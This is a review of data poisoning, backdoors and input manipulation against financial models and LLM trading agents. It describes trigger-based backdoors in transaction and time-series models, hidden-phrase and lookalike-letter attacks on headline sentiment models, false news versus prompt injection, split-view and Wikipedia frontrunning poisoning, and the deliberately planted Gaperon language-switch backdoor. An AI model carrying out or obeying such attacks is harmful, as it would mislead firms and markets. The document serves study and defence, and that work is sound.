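| Liu and colleagues | Road traffic (PEMS03, PEMS04, PEMS08), weather, electricity transformers (ETTh1) | No | Training data |

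### Merchant codes in bank records

Bank transactions are closer to text than to prices, because each one carries a merchant category code from a fixed list, showing what kind of business received the payment. In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2023) used rare codes as triggers in three open datasets of bank clients' histories. The models predicted whether a client would leave the bank, which of two age groups the client belonged to, or whether the client was married.

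The code is a declared field of a financial record, so these experiments come closer than any of the news studies to a metadata trigger in finance. However, the sequence of codes is the models' entire input, whereas a source or author would be a small addition to a headline.

In the version that uses only data poisoning, the attacker adds rare codes to the end of 10% of the training sequences and reverses the labels of those sequences. Later, the same codes at the end of a client's history should reverse the model's answer. The attack worked for some combinations of model and dataset and failed for others. On the smallest dataset, it needed only one or two rare codes, but four or five common ones. Rare tags had the same advantage in the naive Bayes example.

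The position of the codes sometimes mattered too. On one dataset, an LSTM responded to them only at the end of the sequence, so the backdoor would have stopped working after the client's next few purchases.

#### Changing two entries in the model

In a second version, the attacker alters a clean, finished model. The model represents each code by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attacker changes only the embeddings of two rare codes. A client history without those codes gets exactly the same answer as before, so a bank that tested the altered model on such histories would find no difference.

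Ermilova and colleagues measured success as the share of triggered sequences that the model mislabeled. The clean models were right only 55% to 64% of the time, so even a model unaffected by the trigger would mislabel at least 36% of sequences. On the marital-status data, the altered models mislabeled 82% to 86% of triggered sequences, a clear effect. On the data about clients leaving, the LSTM with attention mislabeled 41%, compared with an expected 38% for a model unaffected by the trigger.

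Some of the effect may not be due to the backdoor. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021) reports that inserting a couple of transactions can mislead an unaltered model. A fair baseline would be an unaltered model's answers to the same lengthened histories, but the results for the altered embeddings do not include this baseline.

#### A model with three outputs

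The third version also involves tampering. The attacker builds a model with one output for ordinary answers, one for false answers and a third that detects the trigger and chooses between them. The detector was correct about 99% of the time on all three datasets, and the false output assigned the attacker's label to at least 94.8% of triggered sequences.

The backdoored model was less well hidden than it appears from these figures. On clean clients, it agreed with a separately trained clean model on between 71% and 89% of labels. A bank that compared its old and new models' answers client by client would notice many changes, although two clean models can also disagree.

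### Why common defences fail on forecasts

Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, adapted thirteen defences from image and text classification to forecasting and found that most gave little protection. They scored the defences that act before, during or after training as follows:

score = ½ · [1 + max(0, 1 − *P*₀/*P*) − max(0, 1 − *C*₀/*C*)]

*P*₀ is the distance between the triggered forecast and the attacker's pattern without the defence, and *P* is the distance with it. *C*₀ and *C* are the corresponding errors on clean inputs. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. The last term prevents a defence from scoring well by ruining all of the model's forecasts.

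Three of the defences are designed to filter out suspicious training samples. Their best score against two attacks on PEMS03 was about 0.54. They evaluate each window as a whole, but an attacker who alters 30% of the variables leaves 70% of the window clean, and the clean part largely determines the result. A fourth defence, designed to reconstruct the trigger, failed for a similar reason.

Two other defences rely on the training loss. In classification, a model often learns poisoned samples at a different speed from clean ones, but in one forecasting test the losses of the two groups became almost equal within a few passes through the data. Partly altered windows blur the difference further, because they are hard to forecast even though they don't contain the full rule. The two defences averaged 0.497.

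Four methods that retrain, repair or protect the model scored above 0.6 on average, but they need a set of records known to be clean. The last three methods check inputs while the model is in use. The best of them scored 0.551, where guessing scores 0.5, and the checks made each forecast take 4 to 100 times as long.

#### Training from a reliable pool

TimeGuard judges each variable in each window separately. If *m* is 1 for a pair of window *t* and variable *c* that it currently trusts, and 0 for any other pair, the training loss is

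loss = Σ *m*ₜ,꜀ · (forecast error for variable *c* in window *t*) / Σ *m*ₜ,꜀

If one stock has a false price, the developer can then keep the other stocks' data for the same days. The model may still receive the trigger in its input, but it is not trained to produce the target pattern for any pair with *m* = 0.

TimeGuard's first trusted pairs are those that pass two tests. The first test uses a second model to reconstruct the past from the future. The attacker's planted link runs from trigger to pattern and may not work in reverse, so windows that are easy to reconstruct backwards are more likely to be clean. The second test compares windows with one another and selects those with few close matches, because a successful backdoor tends to need many similar poisoned windows. Each test keeps 20% of the windows for a variable.

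The model trains on this pool for ten passes. Over the next ninety, TimeGuard gradually enlarges the pool to half of the data. It first selects windows without close matches, then keeps those the model forecasts best.

#### How well it worked

Against BackTime on PEMS03, TimeGuard raised the distance to the attacker's pattern from 14.20 to 39.30, while the strongest earlier defence reached 22.40. The error on clean inputs rose from 17.61 to 18.05, which gives a score of about 0.81. Without separate treatment of variables, the score fell to 0.51, so the defence depends on that step.

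The result was much weaker on ETTm1, a dataset from electricity transformers. The distance rose only from 0.81 to 1.44, almost the same as with the earlier defence, and the error on clean inputs grew by 14%. The abstract's claim that this error stays within 5% does not hold for every dataset. A triggered forecast can also be far from the attacker's pattern and still be inaccurate.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how TimeGuard works and designs the poison to pass both of its tests. The score fell to 0.74, and the attack became slightly weaker. TimeGuard made training take 1.58 times as long but did not slow the model in use. Because the firm has to run the training itself, TimeGuard does not protect a firm that downloads a finished model.

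### What the attacker would have to control in a market

In the experiments, the attacker writes false values directly into a data file. In a real market, the attacker would have to get the trigger and the target pattern into the recorded history, and then put the trigger into the latest prices when they wanted the false forecast.

Suppose a developer trains on ten years of daily prices, or about 2,520 trading days. With BackTime's settings, the attacker picks 76 starting points and alters the eleven days after each, up to 836 days in total. An employee of a data vendor could do this by editing a file, although other vendors would still have the true prices.

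Creating the target pattern by trading would be very expensive, and illegal in most major markets. Suppose buying $5 million of a stock pushes its price from $100 to $101, at an average purchase price of $100.50. If the price drifts back to $100 before the attacker sells, and the selling pushes it down to $99, the average sale price is $99.50 and the attacker loses about $50,000. At that rate, altering 836 days would cost about $42 million, and the larger moves in the pattern would cost more.

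Delivering only the live trigger would cost much less, about $200,000 for four days. Chen and Zhu (2020), in *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, study an attacker who looks for the cheapest way to change the conditions a forecaster measures so that its forecasts follow a chosen path. Their forecaster has no backdoor, and planting one would be worthwhile only if it made the necessary changes smaller or their effect larger.

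Other traders would also distort the shape while the attacker was building it. The backdoor experiments insert each trigger exactly, so they do not show how well an approximate one would work. An attacker who could change the feed without trading in the market would avoid the cost and the distortion.

Some of the price model's inputs are cheaper to manipulate than the closing price. In a thinly traded share, a single small trade may set the day's high, and someone who trades with themselves can raise the volume for little more than the fees. Transaction records are even cheaper to manipulate, because a bank client can add a rare merchant code by buying something from the right kind of shop. Getting false labels into the bank's training data is the harder part of that attack.

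An attacker could also choose a price pattern that occurs naturally, such as four daily falls in a row. This would remove the cost of delivering the trigger. But as with any common trigger, the attacker would have to poison more of the price history, and the model would give false forecasts whenever the share fell four days in a row.

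## What can a manipulated feed do to a model that has no backdoor?

An attacker who can alter a live feed may not need a backdoor. In ordinary training, models learn to respond to many features of a record besides its message, such as the format of its numbers or the wording that makes a claim sound credible. A small change to one of these features can reverse a model's output, even if nobody has tampered with the model or its training data.

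A manipulated feed can make a model with no backdoor look as if it has one. Suppose a sentiment model scores ordinary headlines correctly but gives −0.9 to every headline with a certain hidden clause. That behaviour fits both conditions of a backdoored model. But if the clause is about layoffs, almost any sentiment model that receives it will respond similarly, without anyone having planted the response. Such ordinary input sensitivity comes from training that nobody tampered with, or from a program that passes the model text it should have removed.

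*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early financial example, attacked three models that predict from tweets and past prices whether a share will rise or fall. The researchers copied a real tweet, replaced one word with a near-synonym, and added the copy to the model's input. Depending on the model and method, this changed 11.8% to 19.7% of predictions that had been correct, compared with 4.5% to 11.9% for random changes. They chose the words using the model's internal calculations, which an outsider would not have. In a two-year simulation with one of the models, $10,000 shrank to about $4,300 under attack and to about $7,500 without an attack.

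### Invisible changes to headlines

Rizvani and colleagues measured how much such errors cost the whole ten-stock trading system described earlier. Their attacker alters the headlines about one stock on one day in the fourteen months from February 2024 to April 2025. They tested two alterations that a human reader would not see.

One alteration replaces Latin letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same. On 1 August 2024, the system matched eight of nine original headlines to Nvidia, but none of the altered ones. The system discards headlines it cannot match to a company, so the alteration had the same effect as deleting Nvidia's news for the day. Sentiment scores also moved by at most 0.22, but this had no effect on trading because the headlines were discarded.

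The other alteration adds a short phrase about losses and layoffs, inside markup that hides it from human readers but not from the sentiment model. It changed the scores of seven of the nine Nvidia headlines from positive to negative, including one that fell from 0.90 to −0.92. The other two scores were already negative and fell further.

The researchers then simulated every combination of stock, day and alteration, about 8,000 in all, and compared each final return with the 19.22% that the system earned without an attack.

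| Result with FinBERT | Lookalike letters | Hidden phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on headlines | 99.1% no longer matched the company | 65.6% changed from positive to negative or the reverse |
| Average change in final return | −3.67 percentage points | −3.18 percentage points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

The paper's introduction gives the hidden phrase's error rate as 67%, slightly above the 65.6% in its results. Its abstract describes the 17.7 points as a loss of annual return, but the figure is the change over the full fourteen months.

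One day's headlines can have such a large effect because the score stays in the seven-day average for a week, and a single different trade changes the cash and shares available for later trades. The worst case for both alterations was an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024, near the start of the simulation, which left more than a year for the difference to grow. But using lookalike letters on Nvidia headlines a day later raised the final return by 4.58 points. An attacker could not have known in advance which day would do the most damage, so the averages are a better guide to the risk than the worst case. Even in the worst case, the system would have ended with a small profit, so its owner might not have suspected anything.

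#### Other models

The researchers repeated the attacks with nine other language models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still matched 88.4% of headlines with lookalike letters, down from 96.7%, while the match rate fell from 94.5% to 50.0% for GPT-5 and from 90.9% to 11.2% for the finance model FinLLaMA. The hidden phrase reversed the sentiment of 40% of headlines for o3 and 85% for FinLLaMA.

The system was more robust with o3 than with FinBERT, but it returned less when there was no attack, at 16.8%. The lookalike attack changed the return with o3 by an average of 0.5 points and reduced the return with FinBERT by an average of 3.67 points. On these figures, a firm would expect to gain from switching to o3 only if it put the chance of such an attack during the fourteen months at roughly three in four or higher.

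#### Could it happen in practice?

Rizvani and colleagues also checked four common programs for collecting web pages. Only one removed hidden text, and none converted lookalike letters by default. Three trading platforms passed such text on without substantial cleaning, and the researchers notified their operators in September 2025.

As a defence, they wrote a short program that changes the Cyrillic lookalikes back to Latin letters. It stopped the lookalike attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. But an attacker could use other characters, such as a vertical bar for a lowercase "l". A program that replaced every bar would damage genuine headlines that use one as a separator.

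The researchers invited 83 finance practitioners to a survey, and 27 answered. Nineteen said that using AI for sentiment analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry. Twenty-four thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. The group was small, the researchers contacted its members directly, and the answers are opinions rather than reports of incidents.

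Sixteen respondents said that data providers such as Refinitiv prepare their news. Rizvani and colleagues think manipulation inside a provider is very unlikely. A publisher's altered headline could still pass through a provider that does not clean its text, but the researchers do not know whether Refinitiv cleans its text.

### The same market data in a different form

Hidden text adds something to the record, but a feed can also be manipulated by changing only how its data is presented. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) examines such changes, which leave the underlying market unchanged, in a simulation where two or three firms sell similar products. Each firm lets a language model set its price for 300 rounds. The model receives the demand formula, its firm's costs and the recent prices. A rival can change how this information appears to one firm's model, perhaps through a company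 that formats price data, but cannot give the model instructions.

The rival can write a price of 1.47 as "147 cents" or in words, list the firms in a different order, or add a line of commentary, such as a claim that demand is weakening. The commentary is false, because demand in the simulation follows a fixed formula that the model has been given. One number format rounds the price and another can reveal extra digits, so these formats slightly change the information.

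#### Measuring the impact

Lee and Park summarise each market with an index of profit:

Δ = (*π* − *π*_N) / (*π*_M − *π*_N)

Here *π* is the firms' average profit over the last 50 rounds. *π*_N is their profit at the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm could gain by changing only its own price, and *π*_M is their profit if they set prices together to earn as much as possible. An attack's impact is the absolute difference between Δ with and without the attack, and the researchers count an impact above 0.5 as a success.

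In the two-firm market, *π*_N is about 0.223 and *π*_M about 0.337. A profit of zero therefore gives Δ ≈ −1.95, and anything lower means that the firms are losing money on average. The line about weakening demand had these effects:

| Model | Δ without attack | Δ with the line | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | 3.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | 2.76 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | 2.70 |
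| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | 2.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 2.49 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.05 | −1.83 | 1.88 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.53 | −1.92 | 1.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.45 | −1.90 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | −1.60 | −1.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −1.85 | −1.89 | 0.04 |

The attack succeeded on nine of the twelve models, and four small ones ended up with clear losses. A low impact does not always mean a model is robust. Gemma-2 27B earned almost nothing even without the attack, so it had little profit to lose.

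In two-firm markets with the open models, the attack also moved the other firm's price, by 83% to 99% as much as the attacked firm's. A rival that tried this would therefore probably suffer much of the damage too.

The effects of number format and order varied in size and direction. For Llama-3.1 8B, the format changes raised Δ by 1.28 on average and the order changes raised it by 0.99. But this model's Δ without any attack was −1.19 in the main runs and +0.79 in a separate set of runs, a larger gap than either effect. The effect of the commentary is more convincing because the commentary pushed Δ below −3 in both sets of runs.

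#### Was it the message or just the extra text?

A model might react to any added line, whatever its content. To test for this, Lee and Park put neutral sentences, such as a reminder that firms set prices over a series of rounds, in the same place with the same label. They tried three such sentences on three models, and none of the nine results differed significantly from the unattacked market. The line about weakening demand, however, had a significant effect on all three models.

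When the researchers combined the neutral sentences, they found a shift of −0.74 for Llama-3.1 8B. The line about weakening demand shifted the same model by −3.88, so most of that line's effect comes from its meaning.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on four models' internal values to tell attacked inputs from ordinary ones. The linear classifiers separated the two perfectly in all eleven cases the researchers could test. These models had no known planted rule, so a clear internal difference between two kinds of input is not evidence of a backdoor.

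#### Cleaning the input and limiting the output

One defence was a canonicalisation program that deletes the labelled commentary, removes dollar signs and some annotations, and converts cents to a standard format. When the feed contained the line about weakening demand, the program raised Δ from −3.84 to +0.36 for Gemma-2 9B and from −3.95 to −0.21 for Llama-3.1 8B. This was an easy test because the program recognises the commentary by its label. The program would also delete honest commentary, and it does not convert prices written in words or restore the order of the firms.

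The other defence limits the price itself. The attacked firm cannot sell below cost, change its price by more than 15% in a round, or leave the range from $1.00 to $2.50. The researchers also put these limits in the model's instructions. With the limits, Δ under attack was between −1.70 and −1.89 for the four smallest models, so the limits prevented losses on average but left almost no profit. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower Δ with the limits (−1.09) than without them (−0.41).

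### False news and signs of credibility

False news can mislead a model without hidden text or unusual formatting. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests an attacker who can only post in public places that a trading agent reads, as in the 2013 hoax from the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account. The agent, built on GPT-4o mini, uses prices, technical indicators and news about a stock to decide whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade.

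The researchers compared false market information with prompt injection, which is text that tries to give a model new instructions. Across fifteen US stocks, the false information succeeded in 61.7% of 3,750 runs and the injected instructions in 13.8% of 3,000. A quarter of the injection attempts targeted tools the agent lacked, and excluding those, the injection success rate was 16.2%. False information probably succeeded more often because the agent's job is to act on news, so a false report fits its instructions while a command to ignore them does not.

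#### What counts as a success?

Wang and Saxena use a change-from-baseline criterion. They record the agent's decision on the genuine feed, add the attacker's text, and compare:

success = 1 if (action, number of shares) differs from the baseline, and 0 otherwise

If the agent would have held Harbour Foods, the attack succeeds if the agent buys or sells instead. To check for random variation, the researchers reran the genuine inputs 150 times, and the decision never changed. About 95% of the successful attacks changed the action, and the rest changed the number of shares.

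The criterion doesn't account for the direction of a change, but the researchers measured direction separately for false reports of specific events, such as a takeover or a regulator's decision. When these reports changed the model's action, the new action was what the attacker wanted in 87% of cases.

The criterion can also miss an attack's influence. When the agent already owned a stock, it planned to sell anyway, so bad news that called for a sale did not change its decision, and the success rate was 0%. A true report of a chief executive's arrest could also change the decision, just as a false one does. An agent that ignored all news would get a perfect score but no benefit from its feed. The 62% is therefore best read as a measure of how much the agent relies on news that it cannot check.

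#### From 100% to 0%

Two short false reports changed the decision on all fifteen stocks every time. One was about a chief executive's arrest and the other about a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue. When the researchers removed one sign of credibility from the arrest report, either its named source or urgent wording such as "BREAKING", its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same.

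This result is the closest to a trigger, because a few words switch the behaviour on without changing the claim. But real breaking news contains the same words, so a model can learn to rely on them from data that nobody has manipulated.

The abstract presents the fall as a general property of such false reports, which goes beyond the evidence. The fall to 0% comes from one report about one stock. The test was run five times, but at a setting that allows very little randomness, so the five runs provide little more evidence than one would.

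Success also depended on what the agent already planned to do. A false set of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would have bought, because its genuine indicators already supported buying.

#### Larger models and teams of models

In a test of five strong attacks, GPT-4o changed its decision in 44% of cases, GPT-5 in 45% and GPT-4o mini in 65%. GPT-4o rejected the false indicators, which contradicted the real ones in its input, but false reports of events still succeeded against it in 93% of cases.

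Test results also depend on how the false item is presented. In the main experiments, it appeared under a label marking it as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the label was present, but did 46% of the time when the same text appeared as an ordinary first headline. A firm that tested its model only with labelled attacks could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

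In the study's best defence, three analyst models sent their views to a fourth, which combined them into a summary for the trading model. This reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 9% on eight stocks. When three analysts instead debated before the trade, the rate was 74%, probably because the debate produced an apparent consensus around the false report.

Padding the feed with up to 240 other headlines did not help, but none of those headlines contradicted the false claim.

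### How the attacks compare

| | Rizvani and colleagues | Lee and Park | Wang and Saxena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Headlines before they reach the system | The market data sent to one firm's model | A public account that the agent's feed includes |
| What a human reader would see | Nothing unusual | A different format or an extra sentence | An ordinary but false news item |
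| Data | Real headlines and prices | An artificial market | Real prices with false news added |
| What the researchers simulated | Fourteen months of trading in ten stocks | 300 rounds of price-setting by two or three firms | Single decisions on fifteen stocks, and two months of trading in six |
| Main measure | Change in final return | Change in a profit index | Share of decisions that changed |

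Wang and Saxena's attacker needs the least access, but anyone can read the false claim and deny it. Invisible changes to a headline are harder to notice, but the attacker must control the headline on its way to the system. Lee and Park's models set product prices rather than trade shares, so their results are useful here mainly as evidence of how language models read market data.

The success rates cannot be compared directly, even when the criterion is similar. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also counts changed decisions and reports a rate of 26.67% on Bitcoin data. Its attack subtly edits real news and refines the edits using the agent's responses, but an edited item has no effect unless the agent retrieves it.

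A changed decision may also cost little. In Wang and Saxena's two-month trading test, a single false item changed the final value of a $10,000 account by an average of $30 or $125, depending on its direction. A sustained campaign of false good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average, because most of the stocks it made the agent buy went up.

### A test for a learned trigger

Suppose a developer finds that a certain alteration reverses a sentiment model's output, and suspects that some of the training records planted a backdoor. The most direct test is to train a reference model in the same way without those records, and then try the alteration on both. If *r*(*f*, *a*) is the share of test headlines whose label changes when alteration *a* is made to the input of model *f*, then

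effect of the suspect records = *r*(*f*_suspect, *a*) − *r*(*f*_reference, *a*)

These invented results show how to read it:

| Alteration | Suspect model | Reference model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrase about layoffs | 66% | 64% | General sensitivity |
| Rare source tag | 91% | 3% | Learned from the suspect records |
| A different rare tag | 4% | 3% | Neither model reacts to tags in general |

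The last row serves the same purpose as Lee and Park's neutral sentences. It shows that the suspect model responds to one particular tag rather than to unfamiliar text in general.

Comparing the model with another maker's, as described earlier, gives weaker evidence but needs no retraining. All ten models that Rizvani and colleagues tested reversed their sentiment on at least 40% of headlines with the hidden phrase. It is very unlikely that anyone planted the same trigger in all ten, so general sensitivity is a much better explanation.

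Two models can differ by chance even if they are trained on the same data, so the developer should train several copies of each. The developer should also replace the records removed from the reference model's training data with trusted ones. Otherwise that model has less training data, which may include less about a particular newswire or type of company.

Even a large difference shows only that the model learned the response from the suspect records, not that anyone planted it. If a small newswire mostly publishes profit warnings, a model that receives source names may learn from accurate records to treat that newswire's name as a sign of bad news. The developer would have to read the records to tell whether the response was planted, for example by checking whether their labels are correct.

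Retraining without the suspect data is practical for a small model such as FinBERT, at least for the stage when the firm fine-tunes it on its own headlines. A firm that rents GPT-4o cannot do this and can only compare it with other models. In either case, the developer must already have a particular alteration to test.

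## How do poisoned records get into data, and has it happened outside research?

An attacker poisoning a sentiment dataset may need to influence up to three parts of a record: text, metadata and label. Few people control all three. A journalist writes a headline but does not label it, and a contractor who labels headlines usually cannot change their wording.

| Point of entry | Who writes the text? | Who writes the metadata? | Who sets the label? |
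|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Anyone with an account | The account holder (name, tags) and the site (timestamp) | The developer, or the account holder if the developer uses the post's own tags as labels |
| Scraped pages | The site's owner | The site's owner, including the stated author and date | The developer or the dataset's maintainer |
| A vendor's enrichment step | The original publisher | The vendor's staff and programs | The vendor, if the developer uses its tone scores as labels |
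| Labelling | Already written | Already written | Employees, contractors, volunteers or a model |
| Retraining on stored feed data | Whoever wrote the live records | Whoever supplied the live records | The firm's own programs |

Poisoning data through public posts requires the least access, and a developer who stores those posts as live inputs may later train on them. Wang and Saxena report that their earlier review of fifteen academic trading schemes found none that both verified a news item's source and checked the item against other outlets.

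Only the vendor can write enrichment tags directly, but an article's author can influence them, since a passing mention of a company may be enough to add its tag.

A model can also do the labelling. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English language models whose training data was selected this way. A large language model graded 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, and a small classifier trained on those grades then rated billions more. An attacker can find out by trial and error which wording the classifier rates highly.

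This kind of selection can also make unwanted text more common. Godey and colleagues mixed 35 exam questions from three tests into 99,965 web pages and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. One classifier ranked all the questions from two of the tests in its top 5%. A developer who kept only that 5% would make such questions about twenty times as common in the training data. Poisoned text written in a style that the classifier scores highly might become more common by a similar factor, though the experiment did not include any.

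Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) warns that the 90 poisoned examples from Wen and colleagues could slip into a crowdsourced dataset or a contractor's training data. The article describes a laboratory result, not a real-world incident.

Manipulated live inputs can poison training data if a firm trains a new model on an earlier model's scores. For example, a hidden phrase in a favourable headline could make a clean model score it −0.9. If the firm stores the headline with that score and later uses the score as a training label, the attacker has added a falsely labelled record without having to write the label.

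### Labels computed from later returns

Many developers label a headline by whether the share price rose or fell afterwards, rather than having a person judge it, which makes the label much harder for an outsider to set. Suppose the attacker in the naive Bayes example publishes 50 tagged headlines, and the price falls after 25 of them and rises after the rest. The tag then occurs equally often with both labels, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the classifier learns nothing from it. To get 50 negative labels, the attacker would have to predict when the price will fall or cause it to fall.

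This protection disappears if the attacker can edit old records. Somebody who sells a historical archive already knows how each share's price moved after a headline, and could add the tag only to headlines that were followed by a fall. All 50 labels would then be negative and correct, and the likelihood ratio would be about 50 again.

### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

Most poisoning experiments start with the poison already in the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get it there. They examined ten public image datasets, each distributed as a list of web addresses with a caption or a person's name for every image. Users download the images themselves.

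The content at an address in the list can change. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and supply a different image to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and its later users receive different content from the same address.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of captioned images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, the share ranged from about 0.01% to 0.61% in the paper's table of datasets, although its text gives 0.02% to 0.79%. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M took almost a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

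The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests the domains received, and returned an error message instead of images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling the images was enough. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) whose captions suited the attack. A model trained on this copy gave one chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of trials. In a similar test, a safety filter classified a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted a particular picture rather than any picture with a trigger, so they are data poisoning but not backdoors in the sense used here.

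A sentiment dataset that listed links to news pages, with a label for each, would have the same weakness. Someone who bought a defunct news site could not change the labels, but could read them in the list and put unfavourable text and a rare tag on the pages labelled "positive". The dataset would then contain falsely labelled records.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site. An attacker who edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it can get the false version into the snapshot permanently, even if an editor reverts the edit minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

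The English Wikipedia makes a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The program that makes it takes nearly a day and copies articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually estimate when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of the corrections they studied took longer than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

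Carlini and colleagues did not edit any articles to test this. Their calculation uses cautious assumptions about timing but does not account for limits on how fast one person can edit or for bans on vandals' accounts. They consider such large shares unlikely in practice, but an attacker would need far fewer articles.

A news archive has a similar weakness if it stores only the first version of each story. The publisher may correct a false headline within minutes and send the correction through the feed, but the archive will keep the false version unless the developer's program applies the correction.

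### What dataset maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues report that six of the ten image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program.

A strict hash check would also reject harmless images, because many change for innocent reasons such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would discard the other 1.8 million. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

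For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. A delay of one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

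### False news that moved markets

The best-documented attacks on financial news involved false live inputs. In August 2000, Mark Jakob, a former employee of the press release distributor Internet Wire, was losing money on a short sale of 3,000 shares in the technology company Emulex because the price had risen. According to the complaint announced by the SEC (2000), the US securities regulator, he emailed Internet Wire a false press release in Emulex's name, claiming that the company was under investigation, its chief executive had resigned and its reported profit was really a loss.

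Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning. After a news service ran a headline about it at 10:13, Emulex's share price fell from $103.94 to $43.00 within sixteen minutes, wiping out $2.2 billion of market value before Nasdaq halted trading. The shares closed that day at $105.75. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) reports that Jakob made about $241,000 and pleaded guilty to fraud, and that a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison.

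Because the price recovered, a label based on returns would depend on the period measured. From 10:13, the return was −59% after sixteen minutes but +1.7% by the close. A developer who used closing prices would have labelled this very negative headline "positive".

On 23 April 2013, somebody took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted at 1:07 p.m. that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. KQED (2013) reported that the main US share indexes fell about 1% within minutes, and cited a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value. Prices recovered almost as quickly. According to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, the message never appeared on the agency's own newswire, so a system that read only the wire would not have received it.

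The post and the market's fall are well established, but who was responsible for the post is less certain. US prosecutors brought charges in 2016, and the Justice Department's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* attributes the post to a member of that group without naming the news agency. CTV News' *US indicts 3 members of Syrian Electronic Army for hacking* identifies the agency as the Associated Press and says none of the accused was in custody. The charges remain allegations unless they have been proven in court.

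In *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*, Gambini (2015) attributes the crash to trading algorithms because it happened so fast. Speed alone doesn't show whether the algorithms read the tweet or simply sold when prices began to fall.

Neither event involved a backdoor or, as far as anyone has shown, poisoned training data. But both show how metadata can mislead even when it is accurate. Internet Wire did issue the Emulex release, and the false tweet did come from the Associated Press's account, so the source field would have been correct each time. That field identifies the channel that delivered a record, but someone else may have written it.

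### A harmless backdoor in a public model

The Gaperon models contain a confirmed backdoor that entered through training data. Their makers, Godey and colleagues, planted it deliberately to give other researchers a realistic model to study. They chose two triggers of three Latin words each, one to switch the model's output from English to French and the other to German. They added 25,600 samples to the training data for each trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reprints an example in which the trigger appears in the middle of a list in an English passage about broadband providers, and the text continues in French.

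The Gaperon models had between 1.5 and 24 billion parameters and trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, with each poisoned sample appearing once. Godey and colleagues spread these samples throughout training, so no long run of clean data followed that could have weakened the backdoor. They then added the triggers to 1,000 new web texts and counted how often each model switched to the intended language. The models switched between 89.6% and 99.3% of the time, and larger models did so more often.

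In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter model to study how a trigger works internally. They preferred a harmless payload because harmful ones can damage a model's other behaviour and are harder to measure. The French trigger worked 98.9% of the time, and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders. Completely reversing the words reduced the rate to 69.8%.

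Gaperon shows that a backdoor can form during training on trillions of tokens. Its makers put the poisoned samples into their own data, so it does not test whether poison can first get past someone else's filters.

### Malicious cases: confirmed, alleged and possible

A limited search of news coverage up to October 2026 found no confirmed case of a malicious backdoor entering a deployed model through its training data. Articles such as ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* rely on experiments, particularly those of Souly and colleagues. An information sheet by US security agencies and their partners, published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), names poisoned data and the data supply chain as significant risks, but it is a warning rather than an incident report.

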